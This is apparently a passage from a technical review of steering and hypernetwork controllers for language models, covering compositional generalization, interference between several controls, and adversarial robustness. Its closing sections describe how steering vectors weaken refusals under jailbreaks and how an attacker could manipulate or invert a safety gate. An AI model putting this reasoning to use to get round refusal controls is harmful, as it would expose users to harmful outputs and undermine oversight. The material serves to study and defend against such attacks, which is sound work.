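D'Amario and colleagues also tested the effects of the amount and variety of training data separately. They used digits that varied in colour, size and lighting, with 450 possible combinations. Increasing the number of training images tenfold, to 2.1 million, did not improve accuracy on new combinations when the training combinations stayed the same. Training on more combinations improved that accuracy, even with the number of images held constant.

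How many combinations a network needs to see in training depends on its internal representation. According to *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), two combinations for each value of a concept are enough if the representation is a sum of separate contributions from each concept. This condition requires more than being able to read each concept from the model's activations, since the paper found that a classifier can often do that even when the model fails on new combinations.

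### Task identities in a puzzle hypernetwork

Fehr and Torr directly tested the effect of an explicit identity in *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (October 2026). Their hypernetwork solves ARC-1D puzzles, in which a hidden rule transforms a row of coloured cells, for example by mirroring a pattern or moving an object. From three examples, it generates the weights of a tiny network with about 1,400 parameters, which applies the rule to new rows.

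The researchers trained one version on the examples alone and another on the examples plus a fixed random vector that identified which of the 14 transformations it was seeing. They tested both versions on ten compositions of two familiar transformations, none of which had appeared in training. In a separate experiment, they left out each of the 14 transformations in turn, trained on the other 13 and tested on the missing one. A solution is exact only if every cell in the row is correct.

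| Test | With task identity | Examples only |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar transformations, exact solutions | 93.0% | 57.4% |
| New compositions, exact solutions | 0.05% | 1.00% |
| New compositions, correct cells | 67.7% | 75.5% |
| New transformations, exact solutions | 0.29% | 9.14% |
| New transformations, correct cells | 68.5% | 81.9% |

The identity raised accuracy on familiar transformations by 36 points but lowered every measure of generalization. An engineer who compared the two versions only on familiar transformations would therefore choose the one that generalizes worse.

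Yet neither version learned to compose transformations. The exact scores represent 1 and 20 solutions out of 2,000, and 16 of those 20 came from a single composition, removing noise and then mirroring. The share of correct cells is more lenient because it gives credit for cells that the rule leaves unchanged. The 9.14% on new transformations also comes mostly from one case, copying a pattern. The version without identities solved 96% of those puzzles, but its training included a multicoloured variant of the same task. It averaged 2.5% over the other 13 transformations.

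How Fehr and Torr supplied identities at test time probably contributed to the difference. For a composition, they added the identity vectors of its two transformations, and for a new transformation they used a vector of zeros. The hypernetwork had seen neither kind of input in training. The result still shows that the hypernetwork depends on the identity vector, because otherwise an unfamiliar one could not hurt its performance. It does not show how well the same hypernetwork would perform if it had also been trained without identities.

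Training Fehr and Torr's hypernetwork on single transformations, with or without identities, may also have been insufficient because no example used the output of one transformation as the input of another. According to the theory in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), a language model can combine skills to solve a new reasoning problem only if its training included compatible connections between those skills. In the paper's experiments, adding isolated examples of a missing skill was not enough for deeper problems, and recovery required examples that used the skill together with others.

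### Reading every word of an instruction

Another hypernetwork from October 2026 was more successful. *In-Context Adapter Generation for Compositional Generalization in Large Audio Language Models* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to adapt Kimi-Audio, a model that answers written instructions about sound recordings. The training data included about 4.5 million examples of tasks such as recognizing a speaker's gender or comparing the pitch of two voices. The test combined familiar skills in less familiar ways, for example by asking for the language of whichever speaker talks longer.

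The researchers compared a fixed LoRA adapter with two hypernetworks that generate an adapter from each instruction. One hypernetwork first compresses the instruction into a single sentence vector. The other has a separate query for each part of the adapter, and each query can attend to every word of the instruction. In the table, a system would score 100 if it matched the best of the five systems on every task.

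| System | Single tasks | Comparing two clips | Acting on a selected clip | One task on several clips | Several tasks on one clip | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.6 | 44.5 | 79.2 | 2.0 | 76.9 | 57.6 |
| Fixed adapter | 99.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 83.9 | 92.0 |
| Larger fixed adapter | 94.6 | 95.8 | 67.4 | 83.9 | 92.5 | 86.8 |
| Hypernetwork, sentence vector | 97.4 | 90.6 | 87.6 | 92.9 | 86.4 | 91.0 |
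| Hypernetwork, every word | 98.5 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 98.4 |

The word-level hypernetwork was no better than the fixed adapter on single tasks, so its lead comes from the combinations. When naming the genders of three speakers, the hypernetwork was 80.2% accurate and the fixed adapter was 62.6% accurate. The larger fixed adapter had about as many trainable parameters as the hypernetwork, so size is unlikely to explain the difference.

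Guo and colleagues also checked how new their 29 test tasks were. Eighteen had no training example of exactly the same form, but only seven were new when any training example with the same required skills and general structure counted as a match. On the 18 tasks, the fixed adapter scored 89.0, the sentence-vector hypernetwork 92.2 and the word-level hypernetwork 98.1. A single summary vector therefore did not prevent generalization to new forms, although keeping the words separate worked better. The two hypernetworks also have different architectures, so the summary vector may not account for all of the difference in their scores.

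Kimi-Audio reads the instruction in every condition. To test whether the generated adapter also depends on the instruction, the researchers asked Kimi-Audio whether two speakers had the same gender but gave the hypernetwork a different instruction.

| Instruction given to the hypernetwork | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct one | 88.0% |
| Name the gender of the speaker who talks longer | 82.6% |
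| Name the gender of each speaker | 76.7% |
| Transcribe the audio | 65.7% |
| A meaningless sentence | 63.2% |

Accuracy fell further as the instruction became less related to the task, so the adapter carries information specific to the instruction. An adapter for naming each speaker's gender scored about the same as the fixed adapter, which reached 76.3%. The best results required an adapter for the combination of gender and comparison.

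### Predicting the combined score from the parts

A low score on a combination can simply reflect weakness in its parts. Guo and colleagues therefore calculated what each model should achieve if it applied its separate skills equally well in combination. If a model recognizes one speaker's gender with probability p, and its errors are independent, it should answer the same-gender question correctly with probability

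p² + (1 − p)²

The second term covers cases in which two mistakes cancel out.

Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, a strong commercial model, recognized the gender of single speakers with 97.6% accuracy. This predicts 95.3% accuracy at judging whether two speakers have the same gender, but the model scored only 57.7%. It was right on 99.4% of pairs with different genders and 16.1% of pairs with the same gender, because it almost always answered "no". Yet it scored above 92% when comparing pitch, duration or language. A model can thus be good at recognizing gender and at making comparisons but still fail when it has to combine the two, and an average over many combinations would hide this failure.

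### Applying this to steering

CLEVR models learn to see and to interpret questions from one narrow dataset, and that training taught them a false rule about which colours and shapes go together. A steering controller acts on a frozen language model that was already trained on a lot of casual German. Because the model is frozen, training the controller cannot teach it a false rule about which languages and tones go together, but the controller's own condition encoder can still learn one. HyperSteer, for example, relies on a single summary of the instruction, and its published test did not systematically recombine familiar labels.

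Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence for language models in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*. They trained one input vector for each of 15 behaviours, such as answering in Spanish or in 10 to 50 words, to have the same effect as a written instruction. They then froze these vectors, so that further training could not adapt them to particular combinations, and trained one more, a composition token that goes between two behaviours like the word "and". A penalty kept the composition token perpendicular to the behaviour vectors so that it would not represent a behaviour itself.

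Radevski and colleagues trained the composition token on pairs drawn from 11 of the behaviours. It generalized to pairs that included the other four and to groups of three, and the method outperformed written instructions, activation steering and merged adapters. Both the composition token and the penalty were important for new combinations. However, the result may not carry over to vectors added halfway through the network, which bypass the earlier layers. Radevski and colleagues' vectors enter the model where words do, so its pretrained layers can combine them much as they combine ordinary instructions. Gurgurov and colleagues instead train separate gates together, an approach that belongs with the problem of running several controls at once.

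For a single controller, an engineer can arrange the training conditions in a grid. Five languages and four tones give 20 combinations. Training could cover 12 of them, with every language and every tone appearing at least twice, and leave eight for testing. If data is limited, adding a thirteenth combination is likely to help more than collecting more examples of the first 12. The controller should receive the words or settings that describe the language and the tone, without a label for the whole combination. The engineer should train it several times to see how much the results vary.

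The test should score language and tone separately as well as together. If the controller produces the right language in 90% of answers and the right tone in 80%, independent errors would give both in 72%. A joint score of 40% would point to a problem with the combination. For a controller that outputs steering vectors, FiLM's arithmetic provides another check:

v(casual German) ≈ v(casual French) + v(formal German) − v(formal French)

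If the vector on the right steers better than the one the controller generates, the controller has probably learned something specific to whole instructions that does not transfer. If both vectors fail, the parts may not add up in this way, or the model may find the combination difficult under any method. For example, Radevski and colleagues point out that German capitalizes all nouns, which conflicts with a request for title case. Prompting the unsteered model for the same combinations helps identify these cases.

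## Running several controls at once

To get casual German, an engineer can train one controller on recombined conditions, or run two controllers together, one for German and one for casual tone. Two controllers that work well alone can still interfere, meaning that one changes the other's effect. Their pushes can add up or cancel out, and if they have gates, each gate may also respond to changes made by the other controller.

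### How pushes add up or cancel

Suppose two steering directions have length 1, and each control has to move the activation by 4 along its own direction. Alone, each needs a coefficient of 4. If both use that coefficient at once and the directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the activation moves along each direction by

4 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4

which is 60% too far. The right coefficient for both is 4/1.6 = 2.5. With a cosine of −0.6, the pushes partly cancel and the activation moves only 1.6 along each direction.

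| Cosine | Movement along each direction with coefficients of 4 | Coefficient needed | Length of the correct total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 5.7 |
| −0.6 | 1.6 | 10 | 8.9 |

Raising the coefficients fixes the cancellation, but the total change is then twice as large as when the cosine is 0.6, and that larger change is more likely to degrade the text.

The coefficients can need opposite signs, which a gate between 0 and 1 cannot produce. If the first control should move the activation by 4 and the second by only 1, a cosine of 0.6 requires coefficients of about 5.3 and −2.2. The second coefficient is negative because the first control alone would move the activation by 3.2 along the second direction.

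Overlaps almost this large occur in practice. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) compared steering vectors for tones of voice at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B. The cosine was −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". Raw vectors for a set of personality traits also differed in length by a factor of up to 2.8 at layer 7, so one trait could dominate a simple sum.

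### How gates disturb one another

Perpendicular steering directions prevent this kind of interference, but one control can still change another gate's input. A CLAS gate computes its coefficient from the activation h as w·h + b, and w need not point along the gate's own steering direction. If another control pushes the activation by 4 along a direction u, the gate's coefficient at the next layer changes by 4(w·u). When w·u is 0.5, the coefficient rises by 2, even if the two steering directions are perpendicular. A gate trained alone was not trained on such activations, so adding a second controller shifts the first one's input distribution, even on familiar text.

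Gates that correct their own errors can also fail as a group. Suppose that at each layer, every gate measures the activation's position along its own direction and adds the push that would bring it to 4 if no other gate acted. Suppose also that the layers themselves leave that position unchanged. A single gate reaches 4 in one step. With two gates whose directions have a cosine of 0.6, positions that start at 0 overshoot to 6.4, then fall back to 2.56, and the error keeps shrinking because each layer multiplies it by −0.6. With three gates and the same cosine between every pair, the factor is −1.2, so the error grows at every layer. Testing the gates only in pairs would miss this failure, because every pair converges.

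### Training gates apart, in sequence and together

Gurgurov and colleagues tested whether gates work better when they are trained together. They used nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and 126 pairs, each combining one of nine target languages with one of 14 behaviours. The behaviours were opposite versions of seven attributes, such as formal and informal or truthful and deceptive.

For each language and behaviour, the researchers extracted a mean-difference direction d at every layer and kept it fixed. With two controls, the change at each layer is

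h' = h + (w₁·h + b₁)d₁ + (w₂·h + b₂)d₂

They compared three ways to train the gates:

- **Apart:** each gate trains alone, and the researchers then combine the gates without further training.
- **In sequence:** the first gate stays frozen while the second trains with both controls active.
- **Together:** both gates start from their separately trained versions and then train with both controls active, on completions that should show both attributes.

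The table gives average scores out of 100. Each score is a harmonic mean of success at the requested attributes and, for most attributes, relevance to the question.

| Method | One control | Two controls | Three controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates trained together | | 82.5 | 85.8 |
| Gates trained in sequence | | 78.3 | |
| Prompting | 80.3 | 72.4 | 69.3 |
| Gates trained apart | 84.1 | 64.8 | 61.4 |
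| Fixed strengths | 74.8 | 49.6 | 40.7 |

Gates trained separately beat prompting when used alone but scored 7.6 points lower than prompting when used in pairs. Training only the second gate with both controls active recovered 76% of the difference between separate and joint training.

The loss was severe for some combinations. In Gemma-2-9B, the truthfulness gate scored 84.0 alone but averaged 33.1 over the nine languages when combined with separately trained language gates. Fixed strengths averaged 60.4, and training the gates jointly raised their average to 82.1.

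Each of the 108 triples combined a language, a style (step-by-step reasoning, humour or formality) and a safety-related behaviour. The triples left out some of the hardest behaviours in the pairs, including informal tone, so their higher score does not mean that three controls are easier to combine than two.

Joint training does not always repair a gate that works poorly alone, as the results for informal tone show. Across the nine models, the informality gate alone scored 15.4, while a fixed strength scored 48.1. In Gemma-2-9B, jointly trained pairs that included informality averaged 13.8, compared with 73.2 for fixed strengths.

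As in MetaSteer, Gurgurov and colleagues average each grade over all answers before combining the grades, so these scores do not show how many answers had both attributes. They also ran a paired test on individual answers. For pairs of attributes, joint training was significantly better than fixed strengths in all nine models and better than prompting in eight.

### What joint training changes

In Llama-3.1-8B, joint training made the two gates act more strongly at the same time. The average product of their coefficients' sizes rose from 0.080 to 0.459. The coefficients had the same sign at 39% of tokens and layers, down from 71%.

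The pushes cancelled each other only slightly, even before joint training. Gurgurov and colleagues divided the length of the combined push by the sum of the separate lengths. This ratio was 0.765 for gates trained separately and 0.793 for gates trained together, compared with 0.707 for two equal perpendicular pushes. The steering directions were also nearly perpendicular. Gates trained separately therefore probably lost accuracy mainly because each received activations that the other had changed, and because the layers in between responded to both pushes.

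Joint training also omits the anchor term, a penalty for straying from a strength that already works. When a gate trains alone, this term keeps it from shrinking its pushes to almost nothing. Without the anchor term, the average score for single controls fell by 4.7 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.3 in Llama-3.2-3B.

The joint loss has no anchor term, so only the starting point keeps the gates near the strengths that worked when each control ran alone. When joint training started from random weights instead, scores for pairs of controls were 11.1 points lower in the larger Llama and 9.3 points lower in the smaller one.

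### General knowledge

Gurgurov and colleagues also tested both Llama models, with steering, on multiple-choice questions from four general benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy in percent. Without steering, the models averaged 70.7%.

| Controls acting | Fixed strengths | Gates trained apart | Gates trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 62.3 | 68.1 | |
| Two | 41.6 | 62.1 | 63.9 |
| Three | 39.2 | 53.2 | 61.2 |

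With two fixed controls, Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.0%, barely above the roughly 31% expected from guessing, so the steering removed nearly all of its measurable ability on these questions. Either kind of gate prevented most of this loss.

Whether joint training works better than separate training depends on the model. With three controls, joint training raised accuracy from 48.3% to 66.5% in the larger model but lowered it from 58.1% to 55.8% in the smaller one. These results cover only four pairs and four triples of controls, so other combinations might behave differently.

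### Familiar controls, unfamiliar input languages

Gurgurov and colleagues trained on prompts in several languages, then tested transfer with prompts in seven others: Chinese, Portuguese, Hindi, French, Czech, Greek and Norwegian. The model still had to answer in one of nine target languages and one of six styles, all of which it had seen in training.

Jointly trained gates averaged 68, compared with 45 for fixed strengths and 79 for prompting. The gates still helped much more than fixed strengths, but they no longer beat prompting.

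This average of 68 covers different behaviours from the 82.5 on familiar languages, so the two are not directly comparable. The transfer test used only styles, including informality. In Llama-3.1-8B, jointly trained gates averaged about 73 on the same kinds of style pairs with familiar input languages, compared with 83 on all pairs. Much of the apparent drop may therefore come from the choice of behaviours. Calculating retention would require familiar and unfamiliar scores for the same 54 pairs, along with scores for the unsteered model.

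### The cost of each new combination

Gurgurov and colleagues trained a new set of joint gates for every combination they tested, so the 82.5 measures performance on new prompts for familiar combinations. The 64.8 for gates trained separately is better evidence about performance on a held-out combination, because those gates had never acted together before the test.

Training one pair of gates jointly is quick. On an A100, a graphics processor common in AI research, it took 274 seconds on average, compared with 249 for a single gate. Training all 126 pairs would take about 9.6 hours per model, not including the time to train the single gates first or to search for good training settings.

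The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of controls. Ten controls that can each be on or off form 45 pairs, 120 triples and 1,013 combinations of two or more. Training all the combinations would take about 77 hours, even if each took no longer to train than a pair. Testing each combination on 90 prompts would produce more than 91,000 answers to grade.

An engineer could instead keep one gate per control and train each gate alongside a different random selection of other controls at each step. Testing on combinations held out of training would show whether a gate had learned to work with other controls in general or only with particular ones.

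### Learning vectors that stay apart

MAT-Steer, from Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, learns the directions as well as the gates:

h' = h + Σ σ(wₜ·h + bₜ)θₜ

Each attribute t has its own vector θₜ and a logistic gate with a value between 0 and 1. The method adds the gated vectors to the activation, then restores the activation's original length. All the gates act at the same layer, so no gate receives an activation that another has already steered.

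The main part of the training loss makes steered activations from bad answers resemble activations from good ones. It compares the two sets as whole distributions, so the researchers don't need matched pairs of good and bad answers. Three penalties reduce conflicts:

- The first discourages gates from opening on activations that already come from good answers.
- The second discourages gates from opening on bad answers unless the push helps, so that fewer vectors act on each token.
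- The third adds up the squared cosines between vectors. A cosine of 0.6 contributes 0.36 and a cosine of 0.3 only 0.09, so large overlaps cost much more than small ones.

Nguyen and colleagues trained MAT-Steer on truthfulness, toxicity and bias, and tested each attribute on its own set of questions. The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1-8B. LITO is the strongest rival steering method on two of the three sets.

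| Method | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 49.9 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
| LITO | 58.6 | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| MAT-Steer | 61.9 | 57.6 | 60.3 |

Removing the penalty on overlapping vectors lowered truthfulness accuracy by 2.3 points. Removing the penalty on gates opening for bad answers lowered it by 3.9 points, and removing the penalty on gates opening for good answers lowered it by 4.6. Limiting when the controls acted therefore mattered more here than keeping their vectors perpendicular.

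The gates also worked on text from a dataset that Nguyen and colleagues had not used for training. The toxicity gate averaged 0.61 on toxic sentences and 0.08 on neutral ones, while the other gates stayed between 0.12 and 0.14. But each question set measures only one attribute, so these results do not show that a single answer can satisfy all three.

In a separate experiment, every answer was graded on five qualities, including helpfulness and coherence. MAT-Steer's answers had the higher average grade in 56% of comparisons with LITO. A higher average doesn't rule out a trade-off, because a gain in one quality can offset a loss in another.

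Gurgurov and colleagues tried to reproduce MAT-Steer for their own combinations but found its objectives hard to balance, and the second attribute often had little visible effect.

### Following a classifier's gradient

K-Steering trains one nonlinear classifier to recognise all the attributes from an activation, instead of adding separate vectors. During generation, it calculates the gradient of the classifier's output for the desired attributes and uses it to move the activation. The direction of this move can therefore change with the activation and the requested attributes.

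However, steering that changes the classifier's output may not change the model's answer. K-Steering hardly raised the scores for pairs of personality traits in tests by Ghasemi and colleagues. In tests by Gurgurov and colleagues, it averaged 43.2 on pairs of languages and behaviours, lower than steering with fixed strengths. Adding an attribute also requires retraining the classifier.

### Rotating towards a joint target

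ORBIT, the method of Ghasemi and colleagues, needs no gradient training. It extracts two directions for each attribute, the mean difference and the main way in which individual differences vary around it. Together, the directions for all the attributes span a small subspace. For each token, ORBIT then takes these steps:

1. It measures the activation's position along each attribute's mean-difference direction. Attributes with a negative position need correction, and a more negative position gives an attribute more weight.
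2. It adds up the directions of those attributes, multiplied by their weights, to get a joint target direction.
3. It splits the activation into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it.
4. It turns the inside part to point along the target, keeps its length and leaves the outside part unchanged.

For example, if two perpendicular attributes have positions −3 and −4, the activation inside the subspace has length 5, and the target direction is (0.6, 0.8). Rotating the activation to that direction moves the positions to 3 and 4. An extra push can follow if rotation alone has too little effect.

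Rotation keeps the activation from growing as more attributes are added, but attributes can still conflict. Suppose two attributes have a cosine of −0.6 and positions of −4 and −1. If we ignore each attribute's second direction, ORBIT would turn the activation mostly towards the first attribute and move the second from −1 to about −2.3. A correction at a later layer could help the second attribute but might set back the first.

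Ghasemi and colleagues tested combinations of five tones and of five personality traits, such as deception, humour and empathy. A language model rated how strongly each answer expressed the requested attributes, from 0 to 10. The table shows average ratings for two attributes at once.

| Model and attributes | Unsteered | Added vectors | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, tones | 5.06 | 5.72 | 4.91 | 5.94 |
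| Llama-3.2-3B, traits | 1.76 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 4.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tones | 5.07 | 6.00 | 5.05 | 6.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, traits | 1.66 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 3.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tones | 4.98 | 5.67 | 4.90 | 6.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, traits | 1.69 | 2.27 | 1.82 | 3.36 |

ORBIT's advantage was large for traits and small for tones. With three tones at once, added vectors scored slightly higher than ORBIT in two of the three models.

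An average can rise while one attribute gets worse, so the researchers also measured the share of requested attributes that improved in each answer. For pairs of traits in Llama-3.2-3B, this share was 57% with ORBIT and 17% with K-Steering.

### Plain addition at chosen layers

In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) returned to the simplest method, adding fixed vectors. They suspected that earlier failures came from poor choices of layer and strength. For each of three attributes (output language, compliance with harmful requests and conciseness), they tried four layers and five strengths. They then combined the vectors, each at a layer and strength that had worked well alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, they added the language vector at layer 6 with strength 4, and the compliance or conciseness vector at layer 14 with strength 6.

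In all four models tested, which had 8 to 70 billion parameters, controlling language and compliance together worked better on average than prompting. Controlling language and conciseness together generally worked worse than prompting. Controlling all three worked better than prompting in every model, but the results varied more between languages.

Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine well when they are nearly perpendicular. The cosines between the vectors for the three attributes were close to 0, but the language and conciseness vectors overlapped slightly at later layers, especially for languages that need more tokens. For Qwen2.5-32B, adding the compliance vector lowered the score only in German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors overlapped most with the compliance vector at late layers. Kang and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence.

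Another possible explanation is the strength of the prompting baseline. Prompting rarely makes a model answer harmful requests, as the CLAS comparison showed, so steering can beat it despite some interference. Models follow a request to be brief much more easily, so prompting is harder to beat on brevity. Comparing each pair of controls with the scores for each control alone would separate the effect of interference from that of the baseline's strength.

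### Why the results disagree

Kang and colleagues found that adding fixed vectors can work well, but Gurgurov and colleagues found that it scored 23 points below prompting. Both teams used nearly perpendicular directions, so perpendicularity alone does not guarantee success.

The total amount of steering differed greatly between the two studies. Kang and colleagues pushed once per attribute, by 4 and by 6 in Llama-3.1-8B. The combined push has a length of about 7 if the two directions are perpendicular. Gurgurov and colleagues pushed at all 32 layers. At a strength of 0.5, which they found worked best for Llama models, the pushes for one control could total 16 if the direction stayed the same from layer to layer. The median activation in these models had a length of about 11 to 12. A model may still work after one such series of pushes but not after two.

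The tasks differed too. Kang and colleagues used only English prompts and tested two behaviours, one of which prompting can rarely produce. Gurgurov and colleagues mixed input languages and used 14 behaviours.

The choice of tasks also helps explain why ORBIT led in its own tests but averaged only 48.2 on the 126 pairs. It scored 77.9 when the target language was English, above the 70.6 for fixed strengths, but only 22.4 when the target was Arabic. Rotation uses the activation's existing length inside the subspace, and Ghasemi and colleagues report that it has little effect when an attribute's signal is weak. Rotation may therefore be poorly suited to switching a model into a language the model was not about to use.

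Retuning the strengths for each combination can also repair some interference without any gate. In the earlier example, a coefficient of 4 is right for each control alone, but 2.5 is right for both together. Gurgurov and colleagues chose each fixed strength for one control alone and then added the pushes, while Ghasemi and colleagues retuned the strength of added vectors for every combination. A fair comparison would therefore retune every method and also report how each performs on combinations it was not tuned for.

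### Adding generated adapters

A hypernetwork can write one adapter for each of two instructions, and an engineer can add both to the same model. LoRA stores an adapter as two small matrices, A and B, so a layer with weights W and input x then computes

Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x

When two adapters run at once, their changes add within a layer, as steering vectors do. In later layers, each adapter receives an input that the other has already changed, which also happens with gates. If the hypernetwork was trained with only one adapter at a time, it was not trained to write adapters that work together.

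Averaging the adapters keeps the total change smaller but can make each one too weak. For example, if two adapters each move the activation by 4 in perpendicular directions, their average moves it by only 2 in each direction.

Nguyen and colleagues provide some evidence from LoRA adapters trained without a hypernetwork. They trained one adapter for each of three attributes, then merged them. The merged adapter kept 82% of ordinary LoRA fine-tuning's gain over the unsteered model on truthfulness, 88% on toxicity and 65% on bias. Adapters generated by a hypernetwork may combine less well, since each is a prediction that can be wrong.

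A hypernetwork can also generate a single adapter from the combined instruction, as the one for Kimi-Audio did. To choose between this method and summing separate adapters, an engineer can test each on the same prompts and count the answers that satisfy both instructions.

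## Testing against adversarial inputs

A controller can pass tests with ordinary or altered prompts, such as the Base64 questions in FaithSteer-BENCH, and still fail against an attacker who adapts to it. Attacks matter here because steering for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's existing defences, and because an attacker may be able to switch off a controller meant to strengthen them.

### Safety lost while reducing needless refusals

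Goyal and Daumé steered four chat models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. They compared five methods. Three add a direction to the activation, which comes from a mean difference, a linear classifier, or training a vector to make good answers more probable. The fourth, ReFT-r1, combines the classifier with the trained vector. The fifth, partial orthogonalization, takes the direction for needless refusals, reduces its overlap with the direction for justified ones, and removes the result from the activation.

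The researchers also trained the first four methods on harmful requests paired with refusals, to preserve justified refusals. They tested the models on plain harmful requests and on 100 harmful requests combined with each of 25 known jailbreak texts. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with scores out of 100 in the first row and changes in points in the other rows.

| Method | Dangerous-sounding harmless requests answered | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with a jailbreak text |
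|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 43 | 97 | 55 |
| Mean difference | +15 | −4 | −28 |
| Linear classifier | +32 | −10 | −30 |
| Trained vector | −21 | +1 | −19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +5 | −3 | −23 |
| Partial orthogonalization | +57 | −3 | −25 |

In the other three models, steering lowered safety under jailbreaks by 5 to 18 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with the mean-difference vector lowered it by 28 points, whether or not the training data included the harmful examples.

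The mean-difference vector's losses of 4 points on plain requests and 28 on disguised ones are more similar than they appear. If the scores are shares of safe answers, the odds of a safe answer fell by a factor of 2.4 on plain requests (from about 32 to 13) and 3.3 on disguised ones (from about 1.2 to 0.4). Steering may therefore affect both kinds of request almost equally, with plain requests staying safe mainly because they start much further from the point where the model complies.

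Goyal and Daumé found a similar pattern when they plotted the last token's activation along the two directions of greatest variation. Disguised harmful requests lay close to harmless ones. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore affects disguised harmful ones too. For example, suppose a model refuses any request whose activation is above 1 on a harmfulness scale, and the vector lowers each activation's position by 1. The model still refuses a plain harmful request that moves from 5 to 4, but it answers a disguised one that moves from 1.5 to 0.5.

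The plot does not prove this explanation, because it shows only two dimensions and could hide a separation that exists in others. A controller could use such a separation to tell the disguised requests apart.

The same problem appeared when Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on a supplied passage over their own memory. With the mean-difference vector, Llama-3.1-8B followed updated passages more often, raising its score from 35 to 52. Its accuracy without a passage barely changed, from 49 to 48. But when the passage covered a related topic but didn't answer the question, accuracy fell from 46 to 25. Across all models and methods, steered models lost 10 to 25 points with such passages.

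### Steering towards a format

Steering for purposes unrelated to safety can also weaken refusals. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three older models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. One vector made the models more compliant, and another made them answer in JSON, a format for structured data. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON outputs by 6 to 13 percentage points.

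The researchers then gave the models 400 harmful requests without any jailbreak. The compliance vector raised the share of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5% in Llama-3-8B, and the JSON vector raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama-2-7B.

Xiong and colleagues also used programs that rewrite a request in response to the steered model's answers. The success rate of one program against Llama-2-7B rose from 77% to 95% with the compliance vector and to 89% with the JSON vector. Two other programs also succeeded more often against the steered model, by 4 to 14 points, but they attempted only 50 requests, so each of these differences could be due to chance.

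Steering changed the model's word choices most in the first few tokens, where a chat model usually begins either a refusal or an answer. An answer that opens with a JSON bracket skips the apology that usually begins a refusal, and the model then tends to continue answering.

In a preliminary test, Xiong and colleagues reduced the damage by including harmful prompts in the data for the compliance vector. But similar data did little to protect Goyal and Daumé's models from jailbreaks, so an engineer cannot rely on this remedy without testing it.

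These two studies mostly tested fixed directions, and neither tested a learned gate that controls when to steer. The JSON method adjusts its coefficient to the activation, using the simplest form of the closed-loop rule from the robot experiments, with a gain of 1. But it measures only how JSON-like the activation is, so it does not adjust for whether a request is harmful.

### Does a gate add a point of attack?

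A gate could prevent some of this damage by leaving harmful requests unsteered. But it also gives an attacker something to manipulate:

1. The gate bases its decision on the model's activations.
2. The activations depend on the prompt, and an attacker writes all or part of it.
3. An attacker can therefore influence the gate's decision.

Both premises are true of CAST, DSAS and CLAS, so the conclusion holds for them too. But an attacker who can influence the gate can't necessarily control it. A useful attack has to make the gate misclassify the request and still get the model to give the harmful answer.

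Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, makes a stronger claim about gates that compare the activation at one layer with a reference region for harmless inputs. Such a gate will miss any attack whose activation lies inside that region, even if it checks again at every token. (Mitra has since reported errors that invalidate the paper's experiments, but the argument does not depend on them.)

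The claim is true almost by definition, so what matters is how easily an attacker can find such inputs. Goyal and Daumé's activation plots suggest that existing jailbreaks already come close. Gates also misclassify some ordinary inputs, and an attacker can search for more of these errors.

Whether a gate makes a model easier to attack than an always-on vector depends on what the push is for. Suppose both use the same vector at the same strength, and the push always makes refusal more likely. Any prompt that defeats the always-on model will also defeat the gated one, because the gated model gets the same push if the gate opens and has less protection if it stays closed. The gated model can also fail on prompts that keep the gate closed and would have defeated the unsteered model. In this case, adding a gate can only increase the number of successful attacks.

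The reasoning reverses when the vector pushes towards compliance. Whenever the gate stays closed, the model keeps its original defences, so the gate can only reduce the number of successful attacks compared with an always-on vector. An attacker would try to open the gate, but that would only apply the same push that the always-on vector already applies to every prompt.

The assumption of equal strength favours the always-on refusal vector. In practice, an engineer has to keep that vector weak because, as PatchBench showed, it also makes models refuse harmless requests. A gated controller can be applied more strongly for the same number of needless refusals, and this advantage may outweigh the attacks that its gate lets through.

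When a refusal controller's coefficient has no lower limit, as in CLAS, an attacker could also drive it below zero and make the controller push towards compliance. This cannot happen with a gate between 0 and 1.

### An adaptive defence against known attacks

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, designed a controller specifically for jailbreaks. It adds two vectors, one towards refusal and one towards compliance:

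h' = h + λᵣvᵣ + λ꜀v꜀

The coefficients λᵣ and λ꜀ depend on the prompt's position along two directions. The first separates harmful requests that the model refused from harmful requests that it answered. The second separates harmless requests that the model answered from harmful requests that it answered, so it cannot simply represent the difference between refusing and answering.

Each coefficient is a linear function of one position and is kept between upper and lower limits. The push towards refusal is stronger the further a prompt is from refusal, and the push towards compliance is stronger the more harmless the prompt looks. Zhao and colleagues needed only 5 to 15 requests of each kind to find the directions.

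AdaSteer was tested on seven known types of attack, including role-play, ciphers and translation into less common languages. The table gives the average percentage of attacks that each model resisted. Jailbreak Antidote is a steering defence with a fixed coefficient.

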